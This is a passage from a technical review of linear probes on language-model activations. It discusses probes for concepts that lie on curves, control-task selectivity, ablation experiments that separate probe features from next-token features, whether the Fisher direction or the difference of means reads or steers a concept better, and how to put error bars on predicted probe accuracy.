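These formulas assume equal correlations in every direction, which is unlikely in real activations. A usable theory would need the correlation along each principal direction, and formulas that use these correlations for ridge and logistic probes. The universality theorems described earlier assume independent examples. There also appear to be no measurements of ρ for language-model activations.

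### Concepts on curves and surfaces

A single direction suits a concept that is present or absent, but the activations for a quantity such as a date may follow a curve through several dimensions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) develops a probe for such cases. Ordinary regression predicts the date from the activation. This probe also searches for functions of the date that a linear probe can predict well, then finds the direction in which the model encodes each function.

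Modell applied it to Llama 2-7B, using about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and about 17,400 places in the United States. At layer 16, linear probes could approximately separate the decades and many of the states. Some functions of the date were easier to predict than the date itself. Adding vectors that followed the time curve changed the release years the model gave, which is evidence that the model uses this representation.

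The curve determines what a linear probe can read. Suppose a date z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the task is to detect dates in the middle third. If the activation contains only z, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because the other dates lie equally on both sides. If the activation also contains z², a probe on z² separates the classes perfectly.

The Gaussian formula uses the mean and variance of z² in each class, and for that second probe it wrongly predicts an AUROC of 0.96 instead of 1. The conditional Gaussian model could fix this by leaving the curve as it is, but no such formula exists yet for a curve that the researcher has to estimate from the same data. Modell's analysis also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for release dates because the style of titles changes over time.

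### Reading a property and using it

A probe can successfully read a property that the model doesn't use, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. It can even succeed on labels with no meaning. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

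Linear probes need this check too, because Cover's result on random labels means they can memorise the labels of many words. Low selectivity means memorisation could explain the probe's accuracy. High selectivity makes that less likely, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property.

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the features a probe reads. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token, then removed the features that contributed to only one of them. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-only features cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the token-only features changed the token every time and left the score almost the same.

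The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features cut the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25 per cent of cases. Removing the features that were in both sets lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38 per cent of cases. Much of what a probe reads can therefore have no effect on the next token, though it might still affect later tokens, which this test did not measure.

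### The Fisher direction or the difference of means

In theory the Fisher direction classifies best, but Marks and Tegmark found that interventions had more effect along the difference of means than along the direction of a fitted probe.

Garg and colleagues' framework suggests how both results can be right. Each feature has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is active, and a probe vector, which reads the feature. A good probe vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but it can point in a very different direction from its own feature's representation vector.

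The two-coordinate example from the start shows the difference. Its covariance arises if the activation is

y(1, 0) + s(1, 1) + e(1, 0),

where y is the label, s is a second feature with variance 3 and e is noise with variance 1. The difference of means recovers the representation vector, (1, 0), while the Fisher direction is (1, −1).

- **Reading.** The Fisher score is y + e, so the second feature cancels. The difference-of-means score is y + s + e.
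- **Changing.** Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises y by 1 and leaves s alone. Adding (1, −1) raises y by 2 but also lowers s by 1.

In the Gaussian model, the Fisher direction is better for reading a concept, and the difference of means is better for changing it. Of all the shifts that raise the Fisher score by a given amount, the one along the difference of means is the smallest relative to the natural variation of the activations.

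However, if the second feature is also more common in the positive class, the difference of means includes part of it, and intervening along that difference changes both features. The model's later layers also have to read the concept despite interference, so training may have given them weights close to the Fisher direction. The Fisher probe would then be the better description of how the model reads the concept, even if it is a poor direction for interventions.

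Braun provides indirect evidence for the difference of means. Across 36 datasets on assistant behavior, adding this vector to Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations changed the model's answers more reliably when the two classes were better separated along the vector. Vectors from different kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful intervention does not identify a unique direction for a concept. The interventions did not use the Fisher direction, so they don't show whether it is better than the difference of means.

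A direct test would scale the two shifts so that they raise the Fisher score equally, as (1, 0) and (½, −½) do in the example. A later layer that reads the concept along the Fisher direction would respond equally to both, while one that reads only the first coordinate would respond half as much to the second shift. The experiment should also measure side effects on other features, since the two shifts affect those features differently even when they have the same effect on the concept.

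### Predictions with error bars

A researcher should be able to check a theory's assumptions before relying on its predictions. The procedure described earlier checks the assumptions about outliers, activation length and score shape, but there is no comparable check for the assumptions about feature directions.

Limiting results also need error bounds for the actual n and d. Many proofs show that an error vanishes as d grows without bounding it at d = 4,096, where constants can matter more than growth rates. At this size, with a million features in an ideal arrangement, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' worst-case formula allows 32 active features. Their result for random active sets allows far more in the limit, but here it guarantees 99 per cent success for only about 16.

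For a simple probe, a researcher can calculate the error bars directly. The difference-of-means example with 512 examples has a predicted accuracy of 0.88, with three sources of uncertainty:

| Source | Standard deviation of the accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choice of training examples | 0.004 |
| A test set of 1,000 examples | 0.010 |
| A 10% error in the estimate of \|m\|² | 0.02 |

The largest contribution comes from the measured input rather than from the randomness that the asymptotic theory ignores, unless one direction dominates the covariance. In the earlier example with a coordinate of variance 400, the theory should give the range of likely accuracies, about 0.54 to 0.88, instead of a single value.

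The researcher should record the prediction and its error bars before training the probe, as in the learning-curve experiment proposed earlier. In the equal-variance example, the combined standard deviation is about 0.023, so a measured accuracy of 0.80 would be more than three standard deviations below the prediction, which would be evidence against the model.
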